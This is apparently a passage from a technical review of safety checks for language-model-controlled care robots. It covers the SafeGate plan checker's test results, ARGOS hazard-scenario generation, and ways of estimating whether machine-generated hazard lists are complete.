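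### What the checker establishes and what the model decides

Stages 3, 5 and 6 apply fixed rules, so engineers can verify that the software follows them. They can also prove that a plan satisfies a contract in the checker's model of the home. According to *SafeInferCom* (2026), which covers a similar plan checker, such a proof holds only relative to the specification that the checker receives. It does not cover mistakes in translating the request, omissions from the model, or failures of perception and physical execution.

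The language model interprets "evening tablets" as drug B and decides which hazards exist and how severe they are. A small misjudgement can reverse the outcome. If the model rates an unpreventable overdose as moderate instead of high, the first rule no longer applies. If it finds no hazards and no critical missing facts, the sixth rule authorises the request with an empty contract, which every plan satisfies.

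*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) presents a test for two mistakes with non-prescription medicines: approving a dose that breaks the dosing rules, and giving a definite answer without enough information. Designers could adapt the test to prescription drugs and use it to test the first stage on its own.

They can also rely less on the model by attaching the contract to the dispenser instead of the request. The guards would then apply to every release, even if the model overlooked the danger. *Soteria* (2026) uses such contracts for software tools. A language model drafts them from documents, and people inspect and validate them. That review matters because a draft can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether their meaning was accurate remained unresolved.

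A contract for the dispenser would not stop the robot from recommending the spare packet, so the designers would need a separate contract for spoken advice about medicines.

### SafeGate's test results

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 invented commands, of which 83 were safe and 100 unsafe. The other 47 were ambiguous, meaning the correct response was to ask for more information. They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged each command directly, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that check robot plans against temporal logic constraints. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

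| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands referred back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5-Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Not possible |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Not possible |

SafeGate blocked only six safe commands and authorised none of the unsafe ones, clearly the best combination in the table. But with only 100 unsafe commands tested, the true rate of authorising unsafe commands could still be up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

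SafeGate is weak on ambiguous commands. It asked for more information in only 28.3% of these cases, far less often than GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues suggest that it resolved some of the others by reasoning, but by their own definition the correct response was to ask. They also excluded ambiguous commands when calculating precision and recall. For the medication robot, these cases matter most because the 17:00 request is ambiguous.

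In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard authorised 28. The 30 included ten with missing information, so SafeGate did better on such tasks here than on the ambiguous commands. But every task was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would also have scored 30 out of 30. The team describes its trials on a physical robot without reporting how many succeeded or failed. The last three stages, which include the contract and the monitor, therefore have much weaker support than the decision to accept or reject a command.

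### ARGOS: generating household hazards

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only as an analyst. The software picks out risk factors from a short description of a task, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing, and looks up their physical properties in rules written by experts. For a child, these include a height of 80 to 120 cm and the ability to dart sideways within 0.3 seconds. The language model must then construct an accident from one, two or three of these factors. When it combines two, removing either must make the accident impossible.

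For the soup, ARGOS identified the robot's emergency stop as a hazard, because braking to avoid the child could spill the soup and scald her. ARGOS then retrieves relevant passages from safety standards and adds the limits of the robot's hardware. The resulting requirement is that the robot limit its braking when it carries something hot, instead of stopping as abruptly as possible.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 descriptions into 365 hazard scenarios. Gemini-3-Pro scored them from 1 to 10 for physical realism, for how rare or hidden the risk was, and for how useful they were for writing requirements. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems then scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. These are the scores for rare or hidden risks in that sample:

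| Method | Gemini-3-Pro | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |

Both Gemini and the human reviewers rated ARGOS best, which is fairly good evidence that the expert rules help. But Gemini's scores were generally about 1.5 points too high, and it rated step-by-step reasoning slightly above the model alone, which the reviewers clearly did not. They found many of the step-by-step scenarios repetitive. One set about delivering hot water described a slip six times in different words. The evidence for the finished safety requirements is weaker than the evidence for the scenarios, because only a language model scored the requirements.

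None of the scores measures how many hazards ARGOS missed. ARGOS also instructs the model to use only people and objects that the description mentions or the task strictly requires, which makes certain omissions likely. This keeps the scenarios realistic, but if the description contains only the patient, the robot and the evening tablets, the scenarios cannot include the carer who gave drug B by hand at 16:30. Dogramadzi and colleagues criticised hazard analyses done by people for the same kind of omission.

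### Evidence that a generated list is complete enough

Different models produce very different lists. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had five models carry out STPA on three systems, including a medical infusion pump. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. When four of the models repeated the analysis, each usually produced a similar number. This consistency is weak evidence of completeness, because a model can miss the same hazard every time.

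Their software guarantees one kind of completeness. For every control action of every controller, it creates a space for each of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model must fill the space or explain why that type does not apply. But the model also writes the list of controllers, so if it leaves out a carer, the software creates no spaces for that carer's actions. SHARD has the same limitation when a service is missing from its list.

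Independent evidence has to come from outside the model, for example from incident reports, pharmacists or a hazard analysis by people who have not seen the generated list. *SAFARI* (2026) tests several models against real hazard analyses in industry, whereas earlier studies mostly looked at single cases or systems. A similar collection of hazard analyses for care robots would show which medication hazards the models tend to miss.

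A team can also use two lists to estimate how many hazards are missing from both, as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose a model finds 40 hazards for the medication robot, a group of pharmacists and carers finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The model found 24 of the group's 30 hazards, or 80%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46 different hazards, so about four are missing from both.

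This estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent and all hazards are equally easy to find. If both lists draw on the same textbooks, they overlap more and the estimate is too low. With 28 shared hazards instead of 24, the estimate would be only about one missing hazard. Two language models would be a poor choice for this comparison because they were probably trained on much of the same text and may miss the same hazards.
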